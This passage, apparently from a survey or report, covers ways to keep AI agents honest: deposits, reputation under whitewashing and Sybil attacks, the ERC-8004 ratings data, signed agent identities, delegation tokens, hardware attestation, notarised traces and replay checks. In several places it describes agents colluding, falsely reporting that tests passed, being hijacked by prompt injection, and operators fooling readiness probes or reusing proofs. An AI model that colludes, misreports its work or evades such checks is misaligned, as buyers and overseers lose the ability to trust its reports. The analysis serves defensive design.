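*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests deposits more directly, with teams of embodied agents (ones that control a robot or a simulated body) that may secretly collude. Each agent puts down an "honesty deposit", and agents can report colluding teammates. Larger deposits led to less collusion. At model temperatures of 0.5 or lower (temperature controls how random a model's output is), collusion was close to zero in most scenarios with a deposit of at least 2,000 units. At higher temperatures, larger deposits were needed to deter collusion. The audit rule doesn't account for this effect of temperature, because it assumes that a player always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

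The experiment suggests that a deposit can influence what a language model does. The agents were presumably responding to a description of the deposit in their instructions, so the result provides little evidence about operators with real money at stake.

Agents in *Breaking the Secret* also have to put down a deposit when they accuse another agent, since otherwise they could make false accusations for free. Suppose an accuser receives the other agent's $30 deposit if a check upholds the accusation and otherwise loses its own. If checks uphold 5% of false accusations, a deposit above $1.58 makes false accusations unprofitable on average. If checks uphold 80% of true accusations, true accusations are profitable on average as long as the deposit is below $120. Accusers also need protection from retaliation. When the cryptographic protection for reports was removed, agents expected colluders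 to punish them and stayed silent.

Other recent experiments use different incentives. For example, *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assigns tasks to GPT-4 agents partly by reputation, so an agent that performs badly gets less work later. There still seems to be no evidence on the central question of whether agents make fewer false reports when their operators could lose their own money.

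### Who loses the deposit

The audit rule works only if whoever can prevent the lie bears the loss. That is usually the operator, which can switch to a better model, rewrite the instructions or rerun the tests itself. The deposit can then reduce false reports even if the model is never told about it.

A language model has no money of its own. A developer can give an agent a digital wallet, but losing the money in it affects the model's behaviour only if the loss appears in its instructions or memory, or if someone uses the loss to retrain it. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed design for an economy of agents, includes contract code that locks a deposit for each agent and task. The code records the agent's address, which doesn't show who supplied the money. If an investor funded the deposit, the operator may have little reason to protect it.

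An attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection loses nothing, and a rival could cause false reports to make the operator forfeit its deposit. An operator can also put each agent in a separate company that owns nothing except the deposit, so the operator can lose no more than that deposit, whatever damage the agent does.

The buyer shouldn't hold the deposit either, because it could keep the money by falsely claiming that the tests failed. *Payments for Outsourced Computations* addresses a similar conflict over wages with a payment token issued by a bank that both sides trust. The buyer embeds the token in the job using ringers, so the worker can recover it only by completing the work. This suits calculations with exact answers, but other work needs someone to judge the result. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain in which the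 client pays in advance and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

The evaluator could take a bribe, so Mittal suggests that evaluators put down deposits too. If a rerun showed that an evaluator had inflated an agent's results, the harmed buyer would receive the money. Mittal concedes that an evaluator and an agent could still profit from colluding until buyers had seen enough bad results to notice, and that reruns can't expose an evaluator that picks tests the agent is good at.

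Deposits have one clear advantage over reputation. An operator can escape a bad reputation by giving its agent a new name, but doing so won't recover a deposit that someone else already holds.

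## Cheap names, multiple identities and reputation

Reputation gives an agent a reason to behave well, because other agents check its record before dealing with it. But if the coding agent in the refund example skips the tests, reports a pass and gets caught, its operator can register it under a new name and offer the same service the next day. Researchers call this whitewashing. A bad record deters cheating only if replacing the name costs the operator more than the cheating earned.

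### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation players can sustain when names are free. In their model, random pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Everyone can see what each name has done. After every round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

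If nobody can change names, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, one can defect, get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer. It can do this every round if the others treat newcomers well.

The solution is to treat newcomers badly. In the "paying your dues" strategy, established players cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with everyone, but an established player defects against a newcomer with probability q. In a large population where mistakes are rare:

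- An established player expects 1 + αq per round, because it gains an extra 1 each time it exploits a newcomer.
- A newcomer expects 1 − 2(1 − α)q, because it loses 2 each time an established player exploits it.

The difference is (2 − α)q. A cheat gains 1 now and loses this difference in the next round, if it is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

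q ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95, so most of the cooperation remains.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations with a small rate of mistakes, no equilibrium achieves noticeably more cooperation than dues. Trusting newcomers and stopping cooperation only once somebody cheats would be kinder, but players sometimes make mistakes, and a lost connection can look like cheating. In a large population such an event happens in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse. Any rule has to make an established name valuable enough that nobody wants to start again with a new one.

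Newcomers to real markets face dues too. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first. A new coding agent might not be paid until the shop has rerun the tests. Honest newcomers face these dues although they have done nothing wrong, because the shop can't distinguish them from cheats returning under new names.

### One party with many names

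Unlike a whitewasher, who uses names one after another, a party carrying out a Sybil attack uses many at once, for instance to praise its own work. According to *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority limits the number of names.

Suppose a network admits any name whose owner can solve a puzzle within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest computer, so a computer ten times as fast can support ten names. If the network tests names at different times, even the slowest computer can support any number of names by solving the puzzles one after another.

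A reputation system could instead let false names in and try to calculate scores that they can't inflate. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can do this. A symmetric rule looks only at the pattern of who rated whom and gives no name special treatment. (The result leaves out trivial rules, such as giving everybody the same score.)

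Suppose agents B and C both praise agent A, so A has the highest score. An attacker creates three names, A′, B′ and C′, and makes B′ and C′ praise A′. The two groups now have identical patterns of praise, so any symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A.

A planning agent can avoid this by measuring reputation from its own position. If it already trusts B and has never dealt with B′, it can count only praise that reaches it through agents it trusts. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric rules like this resist Sybil attacks, and *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proposes stronger ones. However, an agent then has no single public score, so two buyers can see different scores for it, and a buyer that doesn't yet trust anyone learns nothing from this method.

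### Charging for names

An entry fee can replace dues, and newcomers who have paid it can be trusted from the start. If the marketplace shares the fees among its existing members, nothing is wasted, but some members may stay just to collect their share.

Fees work badly when players differ in wealth. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, 10% of players leave each round, and poor players value money 100 times as much as rich ones. With the payoffs above, a fee has to be at least 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating and registering again. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 units from taking part, so it does not join.

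A registry could require a computational puzzle to be solved for each new name. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this approach for email, with senders doing a moderately hard calculation before each message. The calculation would take little computing time for one message but a great deal for a million.

Suppose the puzzle costs $0.01 in computing time, and each false name earns its owner $0.05, perhaps for posting a favourable review. A thousand names then cost $10 and bring in $50. The puzzle makes the attack slightly less profitable, but the attacker still gains most by creating as many names as it can use. If the puzzle cost $0.06, the attack would lose money as long as each name earned only $0.05. But a single name that obtained a false $120 refund would pay for 2,000 puzzles even at that price.

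Requiring a puzzle for each new name costs honest and dishonest operators the same, like any burned money, so solving one isn't in itself evidence of honesty. The operators differ only in how long they keep the name. If a puzzle costs one cent to solve, an honest agent that does 1,000 jobs under one name pays a thousandth of a cent per job, while a whitewasher, which takes a new name after every fraud, pays one cent each time. A high enough price therefore favours agents that keep one name for many jobs, but it also burdens honest agents that an operator starts for one job and then shuts down.

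Friedman and Resnick call time-consuming registration clearly wasteful. Puzzles are wasteful too, because nobody receives what the newcomer spends. A refundable deposit wastes less, but it doesn't remove the Sybil problem. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study networks in which operators put up deposits to secure blockchain services. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent attacks that use several false names and also prevent attacks in which the attacker's other names avoid punishment.

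### One name per person or company

Another approach is to limit names without charging for them. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and issues at most one such name per person for each marketplace. People can still use ordinary names there, but others treat those names with suspicion. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, without excluding anyone for being poor.

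The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method, called a blind signature, to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter and seals it in the envelope. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant opens the envelope and has a signed name the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary could still guess the owner by watching which name appears next in the marketplace, so the applicant should wait a random time before using the name.

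Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee can get exactly one online persona. They argue that online accountability fails mainly because people can discard their identities, and rarely because of anonymity itself.

The limit of one name has to apply to each operator rather than each agent, because an operator can give the same work to one agent or split it among a hundred. Credentials have to tie all of an operator's agents to the same record. The limit is only as strong as the check on operators. If forming a company takes $100 and an afternoon, an operator can get another verified company name just as easily. Someone can also rent out a verified name they don't need.

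### Vouching with limited trust

A newcomer can also gain a buyer's trust if someone the buyer already knows vouches for it. Vouching needs a limit, since an attacker's names can vouch for each other endlessly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which every vouch has a maximum value in money. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of vouches, and each payment lowers the limit on every vouch in the chain. The limits are restored if the buyer later reports a good or neutral result, but the reduction is permanent if the buyer reports a bad one.

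Suppose honest agents have extended two vouches of $10 each to a fraudster. The fraudster creates more names and has them vouch for each other up to $1,000. Every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two $10 vouches, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at a time, however many names the fraudster creates.

A fraudster could also attack as a buyer, by paying honest sellers through honest agents and then complaining, which destroys trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage because the fraudster's chains can reach honest agents only through a link from the fraudster's side to an honest seller. The fraudster has to create this link by paying that seller and reporting a good result, and a later complaint uses it up too. AgentValve also limits chain length. If chains have at most four links, each dollar the fraudster pays to honest sellers can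 destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents.

In tests with up to 10,000 simulated false names, losses stayed within the calculated limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $120 refund but not for a job worth 10 cents.

The system has to start with some agents that everyone assumes are honest. A new seller can pay one of them for its first vouch, so joining can still cost money. The limit caps the loss from fraud but doesn't prevent it, since an agent can work honestly until others trust it with $500 and then steal the money.

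### Challenging names already in use

Fees and puzzles apply when someone creates a name. *Deception, Identity, and Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, models what happens if receivers also challenge names afterwards. A sender is either cooperative or deceptive, and the receiver can't tell which. The receiver can trust the sender or demand stronger proof of identity. The payoffs depend on four numbers, and the article's simulations use these values:

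- A deceptive sender gains 4 from a trusting receiver, which loses 4.
- A cooperative sender and a trusting receiver each gain 0.5.
- A challenge costs the receiver 0.5.
- A deceptive sender loses 4 if the receiver challenges it.

If receivers challenge a share p of messages, a deceptive sender's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) − 4p, which is positive when p is less than half. But if every challenge lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.5, whoever the sender is, a receiver does better by trusting everyone as long as fewer than about 22% of senders are deceptive. Some deception can therefore persist because it is rare, as in the earlier examples of partly honest signalling.

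Repeated challenges also mean that an agent has to keep spending resources to hold a name, not just spend them once. Someone with a hundred false names has to keep answering challenges for all of them. But an attacker can challenge honest agents too, and the article describes an honest sender that has answered so many malicious challenges that it no longer has the resources to prove who it is.

In a simulation with 800 agents and 1,000 generations, agents copied successful strategies and sometimes mutated. The population could settle into a state where every agent was honest about its identity. This state was stable because other agents could detect and punish a mutant that used false names. The result therefore depends on reliable detection, which a real network would still have to provide.

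Stephanie Gil and co-authors developed a way for robots that communicate by Wi-Fi to detect when one robot is posing as many. A radio signal reaches the receiver along several paths, some of which bounce off walls, and the directions it arrives from depend on where the transmitter is. If one robot claims to be ten, all ten names have nearly the same radio pattern, so the other robots can give less weight to messages sent under those names. The pattern is an index of position, and an attacker would need transmitters in several places to fake it.

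Two honest robots standing close together might also look alike, so a match is better treated as grounds for suspicion than as proof. Software agents have no good equivalent of this check. A hundred agents sending messages from the same data centre may belong to a hundred honest customers of one cloud company.

### Ratings in a real registry

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, has been running since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

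| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
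| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 550,000 agents had registered in blockchain-based markets by October, but the high share of placeholders suggests that such a total is a poor measure of how many agents are working.

The ratings are easy to manipulate because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help less than one might expect. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants to raise the average to 90 has to add

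n(90 − m)/(100 − 90)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more. In the data, the typical agent needed only one.

A rating typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, so the puzzle example has a close counterpart in practice. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the price of a rating. This ratio overstates the incentive to cheat a little, because payments aren't all profit and a better score still has to persuade a buyer. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated scores had led to any losses.

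The ban on rating one's own agent is easy to evade, since an owner can rate it from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet, and they flagged reviewers whose wallets had the same first funder. A shared funder doesn't prove a single owner, because a platform that pays the start-up costs of its users' wallets could leave the same trace. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like the work of a program than of independent customers.

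Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may have been automated filler rather than a campaign to promote particular agents.

The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend buyers to rely on the raw average, so a buyer that asks for a summary has to list the reviewers it wants to count. Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not rule out this kind of asymmetric rule. But buyers need some way to choose reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems the designers expected don't exist yet. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work. Xiong and colleagues found no such registry in operation, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully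 populated.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry tie each rating to a payment or a task, use medians, and limit the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. These changes would make attacks more expensive but wouldn't prevent them, because a fraudster can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Medians also give little protection when ratings are scarce. Rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings on average, which three false names could outvote.

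### Reputation without a stable agent

Hu and colleagues argue that better registries would not address the main problem, which is that language model agents are unsuited to having reputations. They list eight preconditions for reputation and four features of these agents that undermine them. The agents consist of parts that whoever controls them can swap. Their persona changes with their instructions and can drift during a conversation. Their memory is a separate store that an operator can wipe or an attacker can alter. The agents are also easy to copy and replace.

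| What fails | Preconditions | Features responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who acted | Identity persists, and a new one is costly | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Predicting behaviour | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, the same parties meet again, and others can observe what they do | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Correcting behaviour | Agent and community remember, punishment hurts, and others learn from it | Separate memory, easy copying |

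These features also allow abuses other than ordinary whitewashing. An operator can switch to a cheaper model while keeping its good rating, just as it can switch after passing a test. Someone else can imitate a trusted agent by training a copy on its answers. An agent can also complete hundreds of tiny jobs in a few hours, then use the resulting score to win one large job and cheat on it.

Hu and colleagues overstate some of the theory they rely on. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when participants can freely change names, but in that model most cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment until they build a reputation. They also say that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for these agents, whereas Cheng and Friedman ruled out only symmetric ones.

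A more serious difficulty is that punishment can fall on the operator, a company that remembers what happened, wants future customers and can't copy itself for free. A restaurant can keep its reputation when it changes chefs, because the owner loses business if the new chef is bad. Similarly, an operator that swaps in a cheap model risks its own reputation. Hu and colleagues make a similar point when they explain that companies can have reputations because the people behind them lose money or face prosecution.

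They accept this reply where the operator is easy to identify. They think it fails when an agent hires an agent that hires another, because the person blamed had little control over what happened. They think it also fails when nobody is responsible, as with an abandoned agent that is still running or one that pays for its own computing. They expect both cases to become more common. They cite examples of agents that control their own money but don't estimate how many there are. A buyer can also refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifiable operator, or demand a deposit from it. Their argument is therefore strong against ratings attached to an agent's name but much weaker against ratings attached to a known operator.

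Rating the operator restores the incentive to behave well, but the objection still holds for a rating's other purpose, which is to predict behavior. If an honest operator upgrades its model, its 500 good reviews describe a model that is no longer running. If an attacker takes over a well-rated agent through prompt injection, the rating makes the attacker's messages more convincing.

For these reasons Hu and colleagues prefer rules that apply before an agent acts. The payment system in the refund example could refuse any refund over $100 without a manager's signature, however good the agent's rating is. They also want continuous monitoring, automatic blocking of agents that deviate from their declared behaviour, and names bound to an agent's exact configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how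 fine-grained this binding should be. If it includes memory, an agent that saves a note after each job loses its rating every time, but leaving memory out lets an attacker plant false memories in the agent without affecting its rating.

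## Signed identities and proof of what is running

An operator benefits from a good record only if buyers can tell which agents belong to it. Agents can show who their operator is with signed credentials. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that covers the whole process, from creating an agent's keys to checking that the agent is ready to work.

### One authentication, step by step

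Suppose the coding agent in the refund example uses AgentDID, and the planning agent wants to know who it is dealing with.

1. The coding agent's operator creates two pairs of keys and registers an identifier on a blockchain, where a public document lists both public keys. One pair controls the document and stays with the operator. The agent uses the other for everyday signing.
2. The agent asks an issuer, such as a testing company, for a credential. The issuer confirms who operates the agent, tries out its tools and runs a benchmark. It also sends a new prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. It then signs a statement of what it found.
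3. The planning agent sends the coding agent a fresh random number.
4. The coding agent signs the number together with its credential and sends both back.
5. The planning agent looks up the public key on the blockchain and checks the signature and the number. It then checks that it trusts the issuer, that the issuer's signature is valid, and that the credential belongs to this agent and hasn't expired.

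Having two key pairs limits the harm from a theft. If someone copies the agent's files, the operator can use the control key to replace the stolen key in the public document.

The planning agent should also check whether the issuer has revoked the credential, perhaps because its holder failed a later test. Issuers can publish revocations in a register for receivers to consult. AgentDID's procedure doesn't include this check, so a revoked credential stays usable until it expires.

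In tests on an Ethereum test network, registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average Ethereum prices for the year to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. With the checks described below, the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents used it or 50 pairs did at once. That delay is tolerable before a $120 refund, but too long to repeat for every message. Registration also costs far too little to deter whitewashing, so a buyer should give weight to the credential and its issuer, and very little to the identifier alone.

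### Checking the agent's current state

A credential describes the agent as it was when the issuer tested it. AgentDID adds two checks at the time of the job.

In the readiness probe, the planning agent gives another agent a small task, such as summarising a passage, fetching today's date with one tool and computing the passage's hash with another. The planning agent can recompute the hash itself, and a language model judges whether the rest of the answer fits what the tools returned. A correct answer within the deadline shows that whatever answered can follow instructions and use those tools. A slow answer suggests that the other agent is busy.

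In the context check, both agents hash their records of the conversation so far, and the coding agent signs and sends its hash. If the hashes differ, one agent has lost or changed part of its record, for instance after a restart.

Xu and colleagues present a proof that faking either check is infeasible, but it covers less than it appears to. It treats a signature as forged if the agent didn't compute the signed hash from its real context, but the agent holds the key and can sign any hash. Its operator could hash an accurate log of the conversation while feeding the model something else. The proof also defines readiness as the behaviour the probe observes, so an agent that forwards the probe to a better model counts as ready. Both checks should catch faults such as a broken tool, but they are much weaker against a deceptive operator. The experiments measured speed and cost and didn't include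 any attacks.

### Delegation

Receivers often need to know whose authority an agent is using as well as who runs it. Many agents log in as their user. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls this impersonation and warns that a service then can't tell from its records whether the agent or the person took an action.

In delegation, a person gives an agent limited authority to act under its own name. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. The service that manages logins issues a signed permit, called a token, that can name both the person and the agent and list what the agent may do.

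Suppose the shop's manager lets the planning agent approve refunds of up to $200 on order 81 until Friday. The planning agent can then give the payment agent a narrower token that allows one refund of $120. Each agent in the chain may narrow the authority it received but never widen it. The planning agent can request the narrower token from the login service, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a token format, such as Macaroons or Biscuits, that lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

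Authority that spreads this way is hard to withdraw. If the manager cancels the grant on Wednesday, a payment server that checks permits offline may still accept a permit that the planning agent passed along on Tuesday. South calls revocation along such chains a largely unsolved problem. Standards for broadcasting cancellations exist, but every server in the chain has to support them. In the meantime, South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a permit. If the payment server enforces a limit of one refund, the agent can't issue a second, even if the cancellation arrives late.

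People can also grant authority carelessly. If an agent asks permission for every step, its user will soon start clicking "approve" without reading. South therefore favours setting rules in advance, such as a spending limit, and sending only unusual requests to the person's phone.

### How far the standards have got

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) assesses ten standards, regulations and guidelines against what agents need, and rates only one entry, the related standards WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for production. Under SPIFFE, a company's identity service inspects a running program, for example by checking the hash of its software package, before giving it a short-lived credential. This works well inside one company but is much harder between companies because, as South points out, the identity service has to know and control the infrastructure it vouches for.

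OAuth is rated "partial". It handles one step of delegation, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets a server trace authority through several agents back to a person. No widely used token format records the whole chain. Servers also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program can't reliably tell whether one company's "manage billing" is broader than another's "issue refunds".

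Practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% have them use shared keys. A shared key doesn't identify which agent sent a request.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A correct answer to a fresh challenge proves that whoever produced it could use the secret key at that moment. A credential shows that an issuer once vouched for the agent registered with that key.

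Neither shows which model is answering now, because the operator can switch models after the issuer's test, or forward the test prompt to a strong model it uses for nothing else. One proposed framework puts a hash of the model in the agent's identity document. Otsuka and colleagues say that any change to the model then invalidates the identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that the hash is only a statement backed by an issuer, and that nothing compares it with the model actually running. They are right, since an operator can swap the model and leave the old hash in place. Their own framework checks the agent's behaviour for signs of a swap.

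A signature doesn't reveal that an agent has been hijacked either, because the agent's keys still work. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that an attacker tricks into misusing its own permissions. Narrow permits limit the damage, because a payment agent authorized to issue one $120 refund can misdirect only $120.

A signature doesn't make a claim true either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that operators write their own A2A Agent Cards and nobody else confirms the contents, even when the cards are signed. But a signature does help others hold the signer responsible. If the coding agent signs "the tests passed" and they didn't, the shop can show a court or an escrow service who made the claim.

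### When a service refuses agents

A service may turn agents away even if it can identify them. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned third-party AI assistants from booking or changing flights without its written permission. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the ban includes assistants that a traveller supervises, and United says it will cancel bookings that break the rule.

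United's main stated concern was security. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline warned of exposed account credentials, unintended purchases and lost air miles. Delegation could reduce these risks, because a permit to buy one ticket for up to $400 doesn't require the traveller's password or give access to their miles.

Delegation wouldn't settle United's other objections, though. The airline says travellers must personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items. It also has a commercial motive, since its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to create another middleman. Other companies have set different limits. Southwest lets customers search for flights through ChatGPT but has them pay on its own website, while JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from customer accounts a month before United's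 ban, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*.

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their requests to websites, so that sites can tell responsible agents from other bots. But a site that bans all agents gives them a reason not to sign, because identifying themselves makes them easy to block, and they can pass as a traveller by using that person's password and browser. Travel Noire relays a report that United Airlines has detected relatively few bookings by agents, which could mean that they are rare or that they are hard to spot. Signing is likely to catch on only where sites give identified agents something in return, such as better access.

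### Attestation by hardware

A key built into the computer's processor can show what software is using the agent's key, which the agent's key can't do on its own. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside.

The operator loads the agent's program into the sealed area, along with the model if the agent runs its own. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash together with a random number from the receiver. The receiver checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the program creates a key pair inside the sealed area and the signed statement includes the public key, the receiver can also tell that later messages signed with the private key come from that program.

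Running a model this way adds little overhead compared with the alternatives. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, estimate that it takes up to about 1.3 times as long, and note that recent graphics processors can protect even large models. The receiver has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area, but attackers have found ways to extract keys from such hardware and could use a stolen key to sign a false statement about any software.

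Even a sound attestation shows only what the processor loaded. A matching hash gives little assurance if nobody has examined the software it identifies, and even a legitimate program can follow malicious instructions on a web page. Attestation also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. An agent that calls Claude or ChatGPT over the internet can prove which harness it runs, but only the model's provider could attest to the model.

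### Verifiable execution traces

Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) partly for agents that rely on a provider's model. The researchers treat the host, whoever controls the machine that runs the agent's harness, as untrusted. A host can swap the model, change its answers or write messages in the agent's name. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

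In VET, each agent has a document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each one. The agent's identity is the hash of this document, so declaring a different model or tool produces a new identity. Hu and colleagues wanted a similar binding between name and configuration for reputation systems.

For the model, VET uses a notary. The host and the notary jointly open the encrypted connection to the provider in a way that prevents the host from altering the record and the notary from reading it. The notary then signs a hash-like commitment to the conversation. The host shows the receiver the request and the answer but hides secrets such as its access key. The receiver checks the notary's signature and confirms that the request follows the format in the agent's document.

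A simpler option is to send the traffic through a proxy that runs in a sealed area of a processor and signs what passes through. This is faster, but the proxy sees everything in plain text, so the method suits public data better than private prompts. Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with short messages.

| Model | Direct call | Sealed proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
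| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The notary's overhead grows because each call sends the whole conversation again. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, which is true of first messages. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, because the team timed direct calls only on a single short message. An agent can limit the overhead by summarising older parts of the conversation.

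They also built a trading agent that proves where each decision came from. It gets market prices through the sealed proxy and decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through the notary. A decision took 5.8 seconds through the notary and 4.2 seconds when they tried the proxy instead, a difference that hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

The receiver has to trust both the notary and the provider. A host that colludes with the notary or steals its key can forge conversations, though splitting the notary's role among several organisations makes this harder. Having to trust the provider is a bigger weakness, because the trace proves that an answer came from the provider's server after a request for a particular model, but not that the provider used that model.

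VET also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a host can reuse an old one. It doesn't stop a host from running the agent ten times and showing only the answer it likes. A trace can prove that a model wrote "the tests passed" without proving that any tests ran. The trace would need a separate proof from the test server to show that they ran, and the combined proof would be only as strong as its weakest part.

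### Proving the calculation

Cryptographic proofs of inference, the calculation a model does to produce its output, remove the need to trust the provider. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. For each answer, it expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that the input and the committed weights give that output. The receiver can check the proof without seeing the weights, and much faster than it could redo the calculation.

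The receiver relies on the mathematics and a correct implementation, and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a notary. But Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes between 100 and 10,000 times as long as the calculation itself. They cite about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters (individual weights), and an 8-billion-parameter language model is over 100,000 times larger. In their 2025 paper, they considered such proofs practical only for small models and simple tools.

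The proof also doesn't show that the weights are the ones the buyer wanted. Someone the buyer trusts has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the right model, such as the one that passed the benchmark.

### Running it again

A receiver with its own copy of the model can check an answer by repeating part of the calculation. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the prompt and the tokens so far. With the same settings and random seed (the starting number for its random choices), a model should produce exactly the same text. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses this to check an answer in pieces. A validator gives its copy of the model the prompt and the beginning of the answer, generates the next segment and compares it with the original.

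In a test with Llama 3, producing a 792-token answer took 32.1 seconds, and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds. If the sender used a cheaper model for the whole answer, a short check like this will probably reveal it.

Finding a small change takes more work. Suppose a cheat has altered two of an answer's 20 segments. If k is the number of segments, f the number altered, r the number each validator checks and q the number of validators, the chance of catching the cheat is

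1 − [C(k − f, r)/C(k, r)]^q

Here C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. Ten validators have a 65% chance of finding an alteration if each checks one segment, and an 88% chance if each checks two.

Ten validators checking two segments each regenerate 20 segments in total, as many as the whole answer contains. A single validator could regenerate all 20 and catch the cheat for certain. Sharing the checks therefore makes sense mainly when speed matters or when nobody trusts a single validator. Checking fewer segments in total reduces the work but lets some cheats escape, which may be enough if the sender has put down a deposit.

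The method's greatest weakness is that honest senders can fail the check. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one model of graphics processor and checked it on another, the texts didn't match, because the processors round numbers slightly differently. Senders and validators therefore need identical hardware and software. Validators also need the model's weights, so outsiders can't check closed models such as Claude. And if the sender chooses the random seed, it can try many seeds and submit the answer it prefers.

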